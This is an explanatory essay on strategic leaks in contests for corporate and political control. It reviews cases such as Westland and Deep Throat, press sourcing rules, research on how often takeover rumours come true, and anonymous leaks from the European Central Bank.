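# Strategic leaks in contests for control, and how far to trust insider reporting

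## What strategic leaks are and why insiders talk

When people fight over who will run or own an organisation, some insiders talk to reporters on condition that they are not named, and what they say can affect who wins. In January 1986, for example, two British cabinet ministers were on opposite sides of a dispute over Westland, a struggling helicopter maker. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, wanted a European consortium to take a stake. Leon Brittan, the trade and industry secretary, defended the right of Westland's board to choose the American firm Sikorsky. On 6 January an official in Brittan's department telephoned the Press Association, the British news agency, and read out parts of a confidential letter in which one of the government's law officers told Heseltine that his case for the Europeans contained "material inaccuracies". The next day's headlines were very bad for Heseltine,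 who walked out of the cabinet on 9 January, and in February Westland's shareholders voted for Sikorsky. The quotation was genuine but selective, and Brittan resigned once it became known that he had authorised the disclosure.

Westland was a *control contest*, a struggle over who will run or own an organisation, such as a takeover battle, a leadership challenge or a boardroom ouster. A *strategic leak* is confidential information, true or false, that an unnamed insider gives a reporter to affect an outcome. If the organisation's leadership authorised the leak but does not acknowledge it, the leak is a *plant*. The British call such anonymous talking *briefing*, especially when an aide does it for a politician. The resulting news story is a *sourced report*, rather than speculation, if it relies on unnamed people said to have direct knowledge.

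Scholars define leaks slightly differently. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a legal study of leaks from the US government, Pozen (2013) starts by defining a leak as a targeted disclosure to the press, outside any formal process, by an insider who expects to stay anonymous. The information must be something that law, policy or convention normally keeps confidential. This definition covers both authorised and unauthorised leaks, while other researchers use the word only for unauthorised disclosures meant to disrupt a decision. The broader definition suits news readers better, because they can seldom tell whether anyone approved the leak.

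Nobody has a reliable count of leaks, but leaking seems common. Pozen cites a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s in which 42 percent of current and former senior US officials said they had felt it appropriate to leak to the press at least once. Only half of those asked replied, and the survey's designers thought the true share was higher. Washington reporters have long said that leaks come mostly from the top, where people have both the information and the press contacts. Later research is more mixed. *Leaking, leak prevention, and decoupling in public administrations*, a study of the European Commission, cites interview research that found ordinary American civil servants leaked as much as political appointees. It also cites Australian journalists who preferred mid-ranking sources because they were further from the political spin.

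### Why insiders talk

Stephen Hess, a scholar of government and the press at the Brookings Institution, sorted leaks by motive in a 1984 book, and most later writers have borrowed his scheme. *On administration leaks* (Hess, 2017) lists six kinds of leak: ego, goodwill, policy, animus, trial balloon and whistle-blower. These cover most of the reasons people leak in a control contest, but leave out one important reason.

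A policy leak is an attempt to win an internal argument. Hess calls it a straightforward pitch for or against a proposal, using a document or inside information to attract attention. People on the losing side have the most use for it because they need a new audience. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the Axios reporter Jonathan Swan asked White House leakers why they leaked, and Garcia collected their replies in *Here's why the White House leakers leak*. One senior official attributed most leaks to "someone losing an internal policy debate". An outvoted minority on a committee has the same reason to leak.

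A trial balloon discloses an idea that is still under consideration, supposedly to see how people react. In a passage reprinted in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, Hess argues that people who truly want a proposal to succeed have too much invested in it to leave it to the press. He says those who release the balloon more often "want to see it shot down", because opposition is easier to stir up than support. So a story that a board is "considering" a sale may well come from a director who opposes it.

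An animus leak is meant to damage a rival. Two of Swan's sources spoke openly about this motive. One cited "personal vendettas", and the other, a former official, described leaking as "strategic to drive narrative, tactical to settle scores".

The European Commission study, drawing on Dutch research, describes a motive that Hess's categories don't cover. Some officials reveal a colleague's early position in a negotiation so that the colleague cannot easily abandon it later. The leak may be accurate about the colleague's position at the time, but if the tactic fails, the reader is left with an account of a position the colleague no longer holds.

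Leakers most often say they want to rally allies or correct the record. In the Harvard survey, the most common reason officials gave was to counter false or misleading information; others wanted to draw attention to an option or consolidate support outside government. One of Swan's sources wanted "an accurate record of what's really going on". These are the most flattering motives available, and the leakers were describing their own conduct, so I would not put much weight on the ranking. Hess, who is also only one observer, guesses that ego is the most frequent cause of leaks, though perhaps not of the major ones, as when assistants embellish stories of struggles among their superiors.

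Motives also overlap. As Hess notes, people who hold grudges against each other tend to disagree on policy too, so one leak can serve both motives. A goodwill leak, which a source offers to earn credit with a reporter, often concerns something in which the source has no stake. Some stories look like leaks but have no leaker, because a good reporter assembled them from scraps and public documents. By 2017 Hess thought the old categories no longer fitted well, because the leaks against Trump looked to him like "almost a war between the permanent government and the president". That description comes close to fitting a control contest, where nearly every motive on the list pushes a source in the same direction.

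A leaker's motive is a better guide to which facts come out, and when, than to whether they are true. An insider who lost an argument can often do the most damage by disclosing what was really decided.

### Why leaders put up with leaks

Leaders denounce leaks but rarely punish them. Pozen reports that, by the usual count, US prosecutors brought roughly eleven criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under Barack Obama. Fewer than 0.3 percent of the leaks of classified information that intelligence agencies referred to the Justice Department, or that officials otherwise documented, led to an indictment. The standard explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and a trial would expose more secrets. Pozen finds this inadequate and argues that leaders tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them.

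The argument begins with plants, which are stories a White House leaks on purpose to test opinion, to warn an adversary without formally addressing it, or to claim credit for something that remains secret, while keeping the option of denial. Plants work only while readers are unsure where a story came from. If prosecutors brought a dozen leak cases every year, most officials would stop leaking without the president's approval, but those with approval would continue because nobody would prosecute them. Readers would work out that almost every remaining anonymous story was a plant, and would treat it as an official statement or as propaganda. A steady supply of unauthorised leaks keeps readers from drawing that conclusion. Pozen compares the result loosely to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player acts unpredictably on purpose, as a tennis player varies the direction of the serve.

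Pozen's main illustration is a set of news stories from 2012 about CIA drone strikes in Yemen, a programme whose existence was secret. Unnamed US officials described its purpose, and several stories added that Yemen's government had consented to the strikes. Pozen supposes, for the sake of argument, that the White House approved these disclosures. If so, it explained the policy to Americans and signalled respect for Yemen's sovereignty without making an official statement that could expose Yemen's leaders to anger at home. This tactic depended on the possibility that an official had spoken without permission.

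Many disclosures fall between a leak and a plant, and Pozen coins the word "pleak" for them. For example, a cabinet secretary might talk to a reporter about her own field without clearing the details with anyone, and the president didn't order it but doesn't much mind. The Westland disclosure was a pleak. Brittan had authorized it, but people disputed for years how much the prime minister's office had approved.

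Pozen's best point against the practical explanation is that agencies also neglect the easy penalties. Internal discipline needs no trial and attracts little publicity, yet when Pozen filed freedom-of-information requests, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no records of administrative sanctions for suspected media leakers. Obama's prosecutions also fit the theory, because critics then began to comb every anonymous quotation from a "senior administration official" for hypocrisy. But Pozen concedes that the study cannot directly establish what officials intended, and the roughly two dozen interviews that illustrate it are nearly all anonymous. The European Commission study found that the Commission's leaders also punished leaks less than they talked about them. They regularly discussed leaks between 2006 and 2015 but sanctioned few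 people, mostly over leaks unrelated to the ones they had complained about. But that study attributes the gap to an organisation trying to satisfy demands for both openness and secrecy, an explanation that does not require anyone to want cover for plants.

Pozen wrote about national security and suggests only that some of the argument may extend to other institutions. It seems to extend fairly well to companies. If a board sometimes briefs the press, and its bankers and unhappy directors talk too, a bidder who reads about the board's minimum price cannot tell whether the board released it as a negotiating move or an insider betrayed the board. Outside forecasters cannot tell either, so they should treat both explanations as possible.

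### How stories describe their sources

The wording a reader sees depends on ground rules that the reporter and source agree on, ideally before the interview starts. Associated Press (2024) defines four sets of rules. *On the record* means the reporter may quote the source by name. *On background* means the reporter may publish the information under negotiated conditions, usually with a description of the source's position instead of a name. *On deep background* means the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone. *Off the record* means the reporter may not publish the information but can still use it to seek the same information from other people. Many sources confuse these terms, so the agency wants its reporters to settle the rules explicitly.

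The Associated Press allows material from an unnamed source only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story, and can't be obtained any other way. The source must also be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know the source's identity and approve the use of the material. The agency routinely requires more than one source, with rare exceptions when an authoritative figure supplies very detailed information. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive for talking.

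Reuters has similar rules, including some that matter in a takeover. Its handbook told journalists that "anonymous sources are the weakest sources" (Reuters, 2008). The version now on its website, *Standards & Values*, omits that sentence but still requires reporters to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, to talk to all sides of a deal or dispute, and never to write "sources" when there is only one. A story from a single unnamed source needs special authorisation. The older handbook also allows an unnamed person on one side of a conflict to give facts about the other side but not opinions, and warns reporters that someone who threatens a lawsuit may be using them to force a settlement.

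These rules filter out a good deal of invention. They do much less to show the reader whose side a source is on.

| Wording in the story | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "People familiar with the matter" | At least two people claim knowledge, if the outlet follows a rule like Reuters' | Their employer, their side, whether they belong to one camp, whether they were in the room |
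| "A source close to the chairman" | A link to the chairman, so the account probably suits the chairman | Whether the chairman approved, and whether the source is an adviser, a friend or a former ally |
| "A senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions" | Rank, workplace and first-hand access | Which faction inside the agency |
| "Administration officials" | They work for the executive branch | Whether they work in the White House or in a department at odds with it |
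| "One observer" | Next to nothing | Almost everything |
| No attribution at all | The reporter is confident enough to state it as fact | Whether a source on deep background supplied it |

Business news usually describes unnamed sources as "people familiar with the matter". The phrase gives almost no indication of which side a source is on, which is what a forecaster most wants to know. It fits the bidder's banker, the target's lawyer and a director who wants to wreck the deal. The plural is less reassuring than it seems, because two people from the same side can repeat the same version of events. In its explainer for readers, *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press asks for more than one *independent* source, which is a stricter test.

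A refusal to comment can be informative too. The Associated Press forbids its reporters to write that a person declined to comment if the story already quotes that person anonymously. So when an AP story says someone declined to comment, that person should not be among those it quotes anonymously, though their colleagues could be. The style of a quotation is a poor clue to who said it. One of Swan's White House sources deliberately used other staff members' favourite idioms when speaking on background, to throw "the scent off me".

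### Mark Felt and the FBI directorship

Mark Felt was the second-ranking official at the FBI in 1972, when burglars tied to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Felt became "Deep Throat", the secret source who helped Bob Woodward of the *Washington Post* trace the break-in towards the White House. Nixon's own tapes later confirmed Felt's main point, that people around the president had organised a cover-up, and Nixon resigned in 1974. According to the Wilson Center's *Leak*, the public took Deep Throat for a conscientious whistle-blower until Felt came forward in 2005 and people began to ask what he had wanted.

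The journalist Max Holland argued in a 2012 book that Felt leaked because he wanted to run the FBI. Its long-serving director, J. Edgar Hoover, had died in May 1972, and Nixon had passed over Felt and appointed an outsider, L. Patrick Gray, as acting director. *Unknotting the Tangled Threads of Watergate Lore* (Bowman, 2013), a review by a former senior counsel at the FBI, lays out Holland's reasoning. On his account, leaks would make Gray look unable to control the bureau, and Nixon would lose confidence in him and see the need for an experienced agent at the top. Woodward was useful because he was junior and unknown, while a leak to one of the FBI's favourite reporters would have pointed to a senior official.

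Holland disputes three other explanations for Felt's leaks. He argues that Felt was not a selfless whistle-blower, since Felt had himself authorised illegal entries into the homes of people linked to the Weather Underground, a radical group. He also rejects the idea that Felt was shielding the Watergate investigation from the White House, because Felt later admitted that nothing could have stopped it. Holland finds spite at losing the job more plausible, but thinks the leaking was too subtle for blind malice. The plan failed anyway, because Nixon already suspected Felt of leaking and would never have appointed him.

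Felt lied freely. When Gray confronted him with the suspicion that he was leaking, Felt denied it so convincingly that Gray kept defending him, and learned the truth only when Felt identified himself as Deep Throat decades later. Felt denied it just as vehemently to William Ruckelshaus, the next interim director. Some of what he told Woodward was also wrong. Holland suggests that Felt may have started a doubtful story that Gray had blackmailed Nixon into nominating him as permanent director.

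Some accounts give Felt more mixed motives. Woodward's account shifted over the years, and by 2010, in a passage that History News Network quotes, it cited Felt's knowledge of the cover-up, his distrust of Gray and his being "disappointed that he did not get the directorship". CNAS's *Leaks, Politics, and Power* (2013) also describes a mixture of principle, bureaucratic manoeuvre and ambition, and says that we will probably never know the proportions. Bowman finds Holland's thesis convincing but complains that Holland attributes thoughts to people without making clear what supports them. There are also signs that "Deep Throat" was a composite of two or three sources, which would make it harder to infer one man's plan from the *Post*'s stories.

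The dispute over Felt's motive has limited bearing on how far to trust the reports. Holland shows that FBI agents had uncovered most of the important facts before anyone leaked them. Felt could read their findings, and others in the bureau could easily have exposed a false claim about the evidence. He was least reliable about himself and, if Holland is right about the blackmail story, about the rival whose job he wanted. Reuters' rule of accepting only facts from a source on one side of a conflict would have excluded some of these statements, but not the blackmail claim, which is phrased as a fact.

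Guessing a source's side from the content of a leak also misled people at the time. John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, suspected a leaker inside the White House because he believed that only people there knew about certain erasures on the Oval Office tapes, but Felt also knew about them.

### Whether a report is true and whether the event follows

*Report accuracy* is whether what a sourced report said was true when it appeared. The *outcome* is the later event that a forecaster cares about, such as a completed deal or a resignation. That event can fail to happen after an accurate report or happen after a false one, so accuracy and outcome need separate estimates. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if its claim is true than if it is false, bears only on report accuracy.

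Leaks widen the gap, because many people leak to stop what they are disclosing. If Hess is right about trial balloons, an accurate story that a board is weighing a sale may be the first move in a campaign to prevent it.

In late May 2019 the *Financial Times* and other outlets, citing unnamed people, reported that the carmaker Fiat Chrysler was in talks with its French rival Renault. On 27 May Fiat Chrysler publicly proposed an equal merger. Renault's board met to consider it and put off a decision while the French state, Renault's largest shareholder, asked for more time. On the night of 5 June Fiat Chrysler withdrew the offer and blamed political conditions in France. The first reports were right about the talks, but anyone who took them as a forecast of a merger with Renault was wrong within two weeks.

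## Takeover rumours: how often they come true

Researchers who study takeover rumours mostly count a rumour as true if a bid follows, even if that bid later collapses. By this test, the first stories about Fiat Chrysler and Renault came true, because a public offer followed within days. Ahern and Sosyura's *Rumor Has It* (2015) found that an official bid followed within a year for 167 of 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011, or 33 percent. That figure is a reasonable starting point when a newspaper reports that a company may be for sale, but few readers should use it without adjustment, because it averages over very different kinds of story.

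### The main count

Ahern and Sosyura searched Factiva, a news archive, for articles in the 33 largest American newspapers that contained both a takeover word, such as "merger" or "bid", and a rumour word, such as "speculation" or "talks". They read the results, discarded the irrelevant ones and followed each story's citations back to the first article to report the rumour, which they call the scoop. The scoop could come from an outlet of any size in any country, including a newspaper's blog. They counted a new rumour about the same company separately only if a year had passed. This gave them 2,142 articles about 354 companies, including American Airlines and Skype.

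They then looked up each company in SDC, a commercial database of mergers. A rumour counted as accurate if anyone announced a bid for the company within a year, whether or not the deal went through.

Stricter tests give much lower figures. Of the rumours, 27.5 percent led to a bid within six months, and 15.8 percent within one month. The story named the right bidder in 15 percent of cases. About 42 rumours, or 8.4 percent, both named the right bidder and led to a bid within a month.

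### What the 33 percent measures

Ahern and Sosyura's accuracy figure counts a rumour as correct if a bid follows. A true report of talks can therefore count as wrong because the two sides gave up in private, and a baseless rumour can count as right if an unrelated bidder turns up ten months later. Such coincidences may matter, since fewer than half of the 167 successful rumours named the eventual bidder, though many named no bidder at all.

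They defend the definition by arguing that readers care about whether a merger is coming, and that a good reporter should weigh the chance of failure before publishing. They also worried that collapsed talks might distort their findings about which rumours come true. They couldn't observe talks that failed in private, so they looked at public bids that bidders later withdrew, and found that bids for large or famous companies were no more likely to be withdrawn. This gives some reassurance about the comparison between famous and obscure targets, but it doesn't show how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumours described real talks.

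The variety of stories among the scoops is a bigger problem for a forecaster. The source was anonymous in 92 percent of them, but the researchers used that label for any article that did not identify a specific source, so it covers both a banker working on the deal and gossip on a trading floor. Of the scoops, 51 percent were pure speculation that a company might make a good target. Another 27 percent reported that talks were under way, and 9 percent reported preliminary talks.

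Speculation may be even more common in later samples. Jia, Redigolo and colleagues (2020) studied merger rumours on Twitter in *Can social media distort price discovery?* According to *Does Speculative News Hurt Productivity?* (Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues, 2021), Jia and colleagues found that 70 percent of these rumours began as opinion pieces or as speculation in the press, on social media or on blogs. If most rumours begin this way, a low overall success rate is weak evidence against a story whose reporter has spoken to people in the negotiations.

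### Which stories did better

Ahern and Sosyura estimated how each feature of a story changed the odds of a bid, holding the target's size, its industry and the year constant. Odds of one to two equal a 33 percent chance, so a feature that doubles those odds raises the chance to 50 percent.

Rumours that made specific claims were more likely to come true. Those that stated a takeover price had roughly double the odds. Compared with pure speculation, reports that the companies were in talks had about 3.7 times the odds, while reports of preliminary talks had only twice the odds. Each additional potential bidder in the story raised the odds by about 10 percent. The odds were about 3.4 times as high when the target confirmed the rumour as when it declined to comment, but only 3 percent of stories included a confirmation.

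Applying these odds to the mix of stories in the sample suggests that roughly 22 percent of the speculative stories led to a bid, compared with 52 percent of those that reported active talks and 33 percent overall. This estimate assumes the stories were otherwise alike. Stories about active talks probably also give a price and use firmer wording more often, so the real gap may be wider.

Rumours reported in vague language were less likely to come true. The researchers counted words from a standard list of 26 hedges, including "maybe", "could" and "perhaps". The odds of a bid fell by more than half when the share of these words rose by one percentage point, or about five extra words in a 500-word article. Anonymous sourcing made no detectable difference, but the comparison is weak because the sample had so few named sources. Only about 19 stories included denials, too few to judge. American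 targets usually declined to comment, whereas British takeover rules give some denials legal force.

Rumours about famous companies came true less often. In 1993 the *Seattle Times* ran a front-page story about whether General Electric might buy Boeing, the region's major employer. General Electric never bid, and the story was based on little more than the fact that its chairman seemed to want the company. One reader complained that the paper had run the story to sell copies, and said they had never before seen the newspaper box outside their workplace empty.

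Ahern and Sosyura think this is typical. About 16 percent of their rumoured targets appeared on lists of the world's most valuable brands, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the targets in actual large mergers. The odds that a rumour came true were 1.65 times as high for a company without such a brand, though the evidence for that figure is fairly weak. Size had a clearer effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the target's assets (on a logarithmic scale) cut those odds by 43 percent.

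Their explanation is that newspapers accept flimsier stories about companies that readers have heard of. Very large companies are also harder to buy, because few bidders can afford them and regulators may object. A story about one might therefore lead to a bid less often than an equally well-sourced story about a small manufacturer. The check on withdrawn bids does not settle this, because it covers only deals that had already become public.

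### Reporters and outlets

The study also covered the 382 journalists who wrote the scoops. Ahern and Sosyura found their ages in public records and contacted university registrars to confirm their degrees. Older reporters were more accurate. A journalism degree roughly tripled the odds that a rumour came true, while a degree in business or economics made no clear difference. Specialists in the target's industry and reporters based in New York also seemed more accurate, but the evidence for both was weaker. Prizes and the quality of the reporter's college didn't matter.

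The size of the journalism-degree effect is hard to believe. Only 296 rumours had complete information for this test, and the researchers tried a dozen traits, so one or two large results could be partly luck. The finding on age could reflect better contacts, or it could mean that newspapers get rid of reporters who are often wrong. A reporter's record is probably a better guide than their CV. Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal* had 24 scoops in the sample, and a bid followed 15 of them.

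Success rates varied a good deal by outlet:

| Outlet | Scoops | Followed by a bid within a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 158 | 39% |
| Dow Jones News Service | 67 | 39% |
| *New York Times* | 38 | 29% |
| Reuters | 26 | 19% |
| *New York Post* | 24 | 38% |
| *Barron's* | 15 | 27% |
| *New York Times* blogs | 12 | 17% |
| Bloomberg | 10 | 80% |
| *Boston Globe* | 8 | 25% |
| *Financial Times* | 8 | 63% |
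| *Los Angeles Times* | 6 | 17% |
| 94 other outlets | 129 | 25% |

These figures do not reliably rank the outlets. Bloomberg's 80 percent is eight stories out of ten, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 97 percent. The *Financial Times* figure is five out of eight. A foreign newspaper's scoop also entered the sample only if a large American paper wrote about the same rumour, which may have excluded its weaker stories. Only the *Wall Street Journal* has enough scoops for a fairly firm estimate, and its interval is still about 31 to 46 percent. Ahern and Sosyura found that an outlet's age, circulation and ownership did not predict accuracy, and that differences between reporters were clearer than differences between newspapers.

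Reuters' low rate may reflect the definition rather than inaccurate reporting. An agency that reports early-stage talks, or passes on market chatter labelled as such, will score badly even if every sentence it publishes is true.

### Other counts

Earlier and later researchers got quite different rates, mostly because they collected different data. Pound and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Clearly Heard on the Street*, took 42 rumours from a *Wall Street Journal* column between 1983 and 1985. They used a column only if it was almost entirely about one company's takeover prospects and reported a consensus among analysts that a bid was possible. Bids followed within a year for 18 of the 42 rumours, or 43 percent. With so few rumours, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 28 and 59 percent, so this result is consistent with the 33 percent found later.

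Pound and Zeckhauser also used timing to work out where the rumours came from. If a banker leaks news of a deal being prepared, a bid should arrive soon or not at all, whereas an analyst's guess could take many months to come true. Only two of the 42 companies received a bid within 50 days, and the 18 whose rumours came true waited 162 days on average. In 29 of the 42 columns, the most prominent news was a recent surge in the target's share price and trading volume. They concluded that most of these rumours came from professionals trying to explain unusual trading, and few from inside leaks.

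In Ahern and Sosyura's newer sample, about 79 of the 167 rumours that came true did so within a month. That is nearly half, compared with two of 18 within 50 days in the 1980s sample. Although the newer sample contains a lot of speculation, it also seems to include a sizeable group of real leaks about deals that were almost ready.

Chou, Tian and Yin (2015), in *Takeover Rumors*, started with 519 American listed companies that the SDC database flagged as the subject of takeover rumours between 1990 and 2008. Of these, 254 (49 percent) received a formal bid. The database exists to record deals, so it is probably more likely to include a rumour when there is a deal behind it. The rate for rumours reported in newspapers is therefore likely to be lower.

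Bloomberg's journalists used a much broader sample, counting at least 1,875 rumours from news services, brokerages and newspapers about 717 companies between 2005 and 2010. Buyers acquired 104 of those companies, or 14.5 percent. The financial blog Crossing Wall Street quotes these figures in *Remember that Merger Rumor?* This is a stricter standard because it excludes failed offers. Andres and colleagues, summarising several studies, report that between 70 and 90 percent of rumours never lead to a public bid.

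| Sample | What counted as coming true | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pound and Zeckhauser: 42 newspaper columns, 1983–85 | A bid within a year | 43% |
| Chou and colleagues: 519 companies flagged in a deal database, 1990–2008 | A formal bid | 49% |
| Ahern and Sosyura: 501 rumours traced to the first story, 2000–2011 | A bid within a year | 33% |
| Bloomberg data in Crossing Wall Street: 717 companies, 2005–10 | The company's acquisition | 14.5% |

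None of these rates measures how often sourced reports come true. The closest evidence is in *Rumor rationales* (Betton, Davis and Walker, 2018), which sorted 2,074 first-published takeover rumours by the justification given in the article. Most were inaccurate, but the justification helped to predict which ones led to an announcement, and there were differences between informative and speculative rumours. The target's ownership may also matter. *Why Investors Trade Unverified Rumors* (Schmidt, 2020) found that rumours came true more often when the target's institutional shareholders had short horizons.

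Rumours about unlisted companies are a useful comparison because nobody can spread them to move a share price. *M&A Rumors about Unlisted Firms* (Alperovych, Cumming and colleagues, 2021) examined 68,044 completed or abandoned deals for unlisted targets in 88 countries. Of the leaked deals, 35 percent closed, against 76 percent of the others. The sample excludes groundless rumours because somebody had at least contemplated every deal in it. It therefore seems that a planned deal often fails to close even when the rumour about it was true.

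However, the comparison has a serious flaw. The researchers classed a deal as leaked if the press mentioned it more than three days before the official announcement, or if no announcement ever came. Every deal that died before an announcement therefore counted as leaked, which lowers that group's completion rate even if leaks have no effect. Troubled negotiations may also be more likely to leak, so to test whether leaks cause failure, the researchers estimated the chance of a rumour and the chance of completion together, allowing the same hidden factors to affect both. They still concluded that a leak made completion about 26 percent less likely. This method doesn't correct for how they defined a leak, so that figure may well be too high.

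### What happens to the share price

Researchers measure the effect of a rumour by the abnormal return, the change in the target's share price minus the change in the market. In Ahern and Sosyura's sample, the abnormal return on the day of publication averaged 4.3 percent. It averaged 6.9 percent for targets that later received a bid and 3.0 percent for the rest, so investors could partly tell which rumours would come true.

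Over the next ten trading days, the targets that never received a bid lost 2.7 percent, nearly all of their initial gain. Investors could have paid a fair price for these shares and still lost money, because a fair price for a one-in-three chance of a bid leads to a loss in the two cases out of three where no bid comes. The better test is the average return across all rumours, which a buyer could have earned without knowing which ones would come true. The average target fell by 1.4 percent over ten days, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. By day 20 the fall had shrunk to 0.8 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

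There is stronger evidence that investors overlook useful details. Ahern and Sosyura treated the gain on the day of the rumour as the chance of a bid multiplied by the gain that an official bid would bring:

*r*₀ = *p* × *r*ₐ

If a bid would lift the shares by 20 percent and the rumour lifts them by 5 percent, investors are treating a bid as 25 percent likely. This is a workable estimate, though it ignores the delay before a bid and any rise in the shares before publication. After allowing for this estimate, the researchers found that a stated price, active talks and hedging words in the story still predicted a bid. Prices rose about two percentage points more when the source was anonymous, even though anonymity did not predict a bid.

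In a test on past data, buying the targets of rumours whose wording looked promising and betting against the others earned about 0.36 percent a month before trading costs. The researchers do not present this as a workable strategy.

Other studies disagree about how efficiently investors respond. Pound and Zeckhauser found that targets' shares rose by more than 7 percent in the month before publication and then barely moved on the day. Buying on the rumour and holding for up to a year earned no reliable gain. Chou and colleagues found that price rises before publication distinguished the rumours that came true from the rest, but the reaction on the day of publication and the day after did not. Ahern and Sosyura found almost the reverse. Because the samples overlap in time and country, it would be unwise to rely on either pattern when judging a single story.

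Repetition on social media seems to make mispricing worse. Jia and colleagues found that heavily tweeted rumours moved prices more, although tweet volume was unrelated to whether the merger happened. The distortion took eight weeks to reverse. Their sample was 304 rumours from 2009 to 2014, according to *Crowd wisdom or rumour mill?*, an article from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers. The distortion was larger when the story gave details such as a bidder's name, a price or the stage of the talks. Much the same details made a rumour more credible in Ahern and Sosyura's sample. They help on average, but anyone inventing a rumour can supply them too.

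The amount of newspaper coverage is a slightly better sign that a bid will follow. In Ahern and Sosyura's data, each additional article on the day of the scoop was associated with about 18 percent higher odds of a bid, and share prices already reflected this. The number of articles does not show whether reporters confirmed the story independently or called the same banker.

False rumours can also do damage inside the company. Andres and colleagues followed about 10,000 rumours that led to no bid for at least two years, and found that the companies' productivity fell in the quarter of the rumour and the two quarters after it, then recovered. The fall was larger for targets than for supposed buyers, and smaller in countries with stronger employment protection. This suggests that employees' fear of losing their jobs was at least part of the cause.

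### Who gains from the timing

A target's shareholders might hope that a leak will attract rival bidders or push up the price. *Origins of Rumors*, a study of a change in European securities rules, offers some evidence that leaks come from the target's side. After countries adopted the rules, which raised the expected penalty for spreading rumours, the number of rumoured deals fell by 40 to 50 percent where the target was in one of those countries, but did not change where only the acquirer was. By contrast, in deals for unlisted companies, the source was most often the acquirer and least often the target when the database identified one, though for most leaks it identified nobody.

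Studies also disagree on whether leaking raises the final price. Ahern and Sosyura found that rumours added about 8 percentage points to the target's share price before the official announcement and reduced the jump at the announcement by about the same amount. The total premium was unchanged, which suggests that bidders recognised the rumour's effect and refused to pay for it. Chou and colleagues found that bidders did pay. Among rumoured targets, each extra percentage point of price rise before the rumour was associated with about 1.6 points more in the takeover premium. But every company in that comparison was rumoured to be a target, so it cannot show what the premium would have been without a rumour.

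For unlisted companies, Alperovych and colleagues estimated that leaked deals that closed did so at prices 16 percent higher, but that sellers lost more from deals that fell through than they gained from the higher prices.

Some insiders also seem to trade before a takeover rumour becomes public. Davis, Khadivar and colleagues (2020) found in *Insider trading in rumored takeover targets* that insiders at 1,642 American companies increased their net share purchases in the year before a rumour first appeared, particularly when the rumour was accurate or well justified. Ahern and Sosyura found no change in insiders' trading in the 40 days around a rumour's publication. The two findings can be compatible, since an insider who wanted to avoid suspicion would buy early.

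Bidders can also manage the news without leaking. When a bidder pays in its own shares, the two sides must agree how many the target's owners will receive. A bidder that has promised $1 billion in shares must hand over 20 million at $50 each, but only about 19.2 million at $52, so it gains if its share price is high while the terms are being settled. Ahern and Sosyura's earlier paper, *Who Writes the News?* (2014), found that bidders paying in shares issued substantially more news about themselves after secret negotiations had begun and before the public announcement. Their share prices rose during the period that determined how many shares they would hand over, and the rise soon faded. The bidders gained from the timing of the press releases, which did not have to be false.

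## The European Central Bank: leaks from the losing side of a committee

Leaks from a committee that sets interest rates are easier to check than takeover rumours. Takeover talks can collapse in private and leave no trace, but the committee announces its decisions on dates known in advance, so researchers can compare a leak with the decision that followed. Traders also react to news about the committee within minutes, so market prices show how seriously they took the leak.

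The most systematic study of such leaks concerns the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its Governing Council consists of a six-member executive board, which includes the president, and the governors of the national central banks, of whom there were 20 in early 2023. The council meets about every six weeks to set rates. Its members are contesting policy rather than office, but they debate in confidence, and when they are divided, those who expect to lose the argument can call a reporter.

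### How researchers found the leaks

For *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks* (2023), Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder collected 368 leaks about ECB monetary policy from January 2002 to December 2021. Their conference slides, *Central Bank Communication by ???* (2023), describe the procedure. They searched the archives of three news agencies, Reuters, Bloomberg and Market News International (MNI), for English-language stories about the ECB that contained words such as "anonymous" or "confidential". They then read the stories, removed duplicates and kept only leaks about interest rates, bond-buying and other unconventional measures, growth, inflation or the exchange rate. They recorded the minute at which each leak appeared.

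The investment newsletter *Leaking like a sieve* counts 1,253 news items behind these 368 leaks, or more than three per leak. Counting news items instead of leaks would badly overestimate how often insiders talked. Leaks still averaged about 1.7 per meeting, and more than four per meeting in the peak year of 2019.

Two of the three researchers work for central banks in the Eurosystem, which would like investors to pay less attention to leaks. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their tables are detailed enough to check most of their conclusions.

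### How far the leaks moved interest rates

To measure the reaction, the researchers used overnight indexed swaps, contracts whose prices reflect the short-term interest rates that traders expect over a given period. They measured how far the swap rate moved, in either direction, from five minutes before each leak to 30 minutes after it. As a baseline, they drew 5,000 ordinary 35-minute windows from similar months and times of day.

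Leaks moved rates on contracts of up to two years about 60 to 95 percent more than normal, and the effect was somewhat smaller for longer contracts. Leaks also moved rates 15 to 30 percent more than public statements by named council members did. The moves were still small. The two-year rate changed by an average of 0.79 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a leak, compared with 0.43 in an ordinary window. Leaks about policy rates moved the two-year rate by about one basis point.

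### Whether the leaks foretold the decision

Ehrmann and colleagues checked whether each leak before a meeting moved the swap rate closer to its level after the meeting. Suppose the two-year rate was 2.00 percent before a leak, 2.02 percent after it and 2.05 percent after the council announced its decision. The leak would have reduced the gap from five basis points to three, and a trader who followed it would have been better informed. On average, leaks made no detectable difference to the gap at any maturity from three months to ten years. Statements by named members reduced it at maturities of up to two years, but only by about 0.04 or 0.05 basis points each.

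*Anonymous Eurosystem leaks* (2023), a blog post for the ECB, concluded that market participants "would be well advised to ignore" such leaks in most cases. That advice is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The test covered fewer than 300 leaks but around 5,000 named statements, so the estimate for leaks is much less precise. At the three-month maturity, for example, the margin of error is wide enough that leaks could have been misleading or three times as informative as named statements. The data give no reason to think that leaks predict decisions, but they cannot show that leaks are less informative than named statements.

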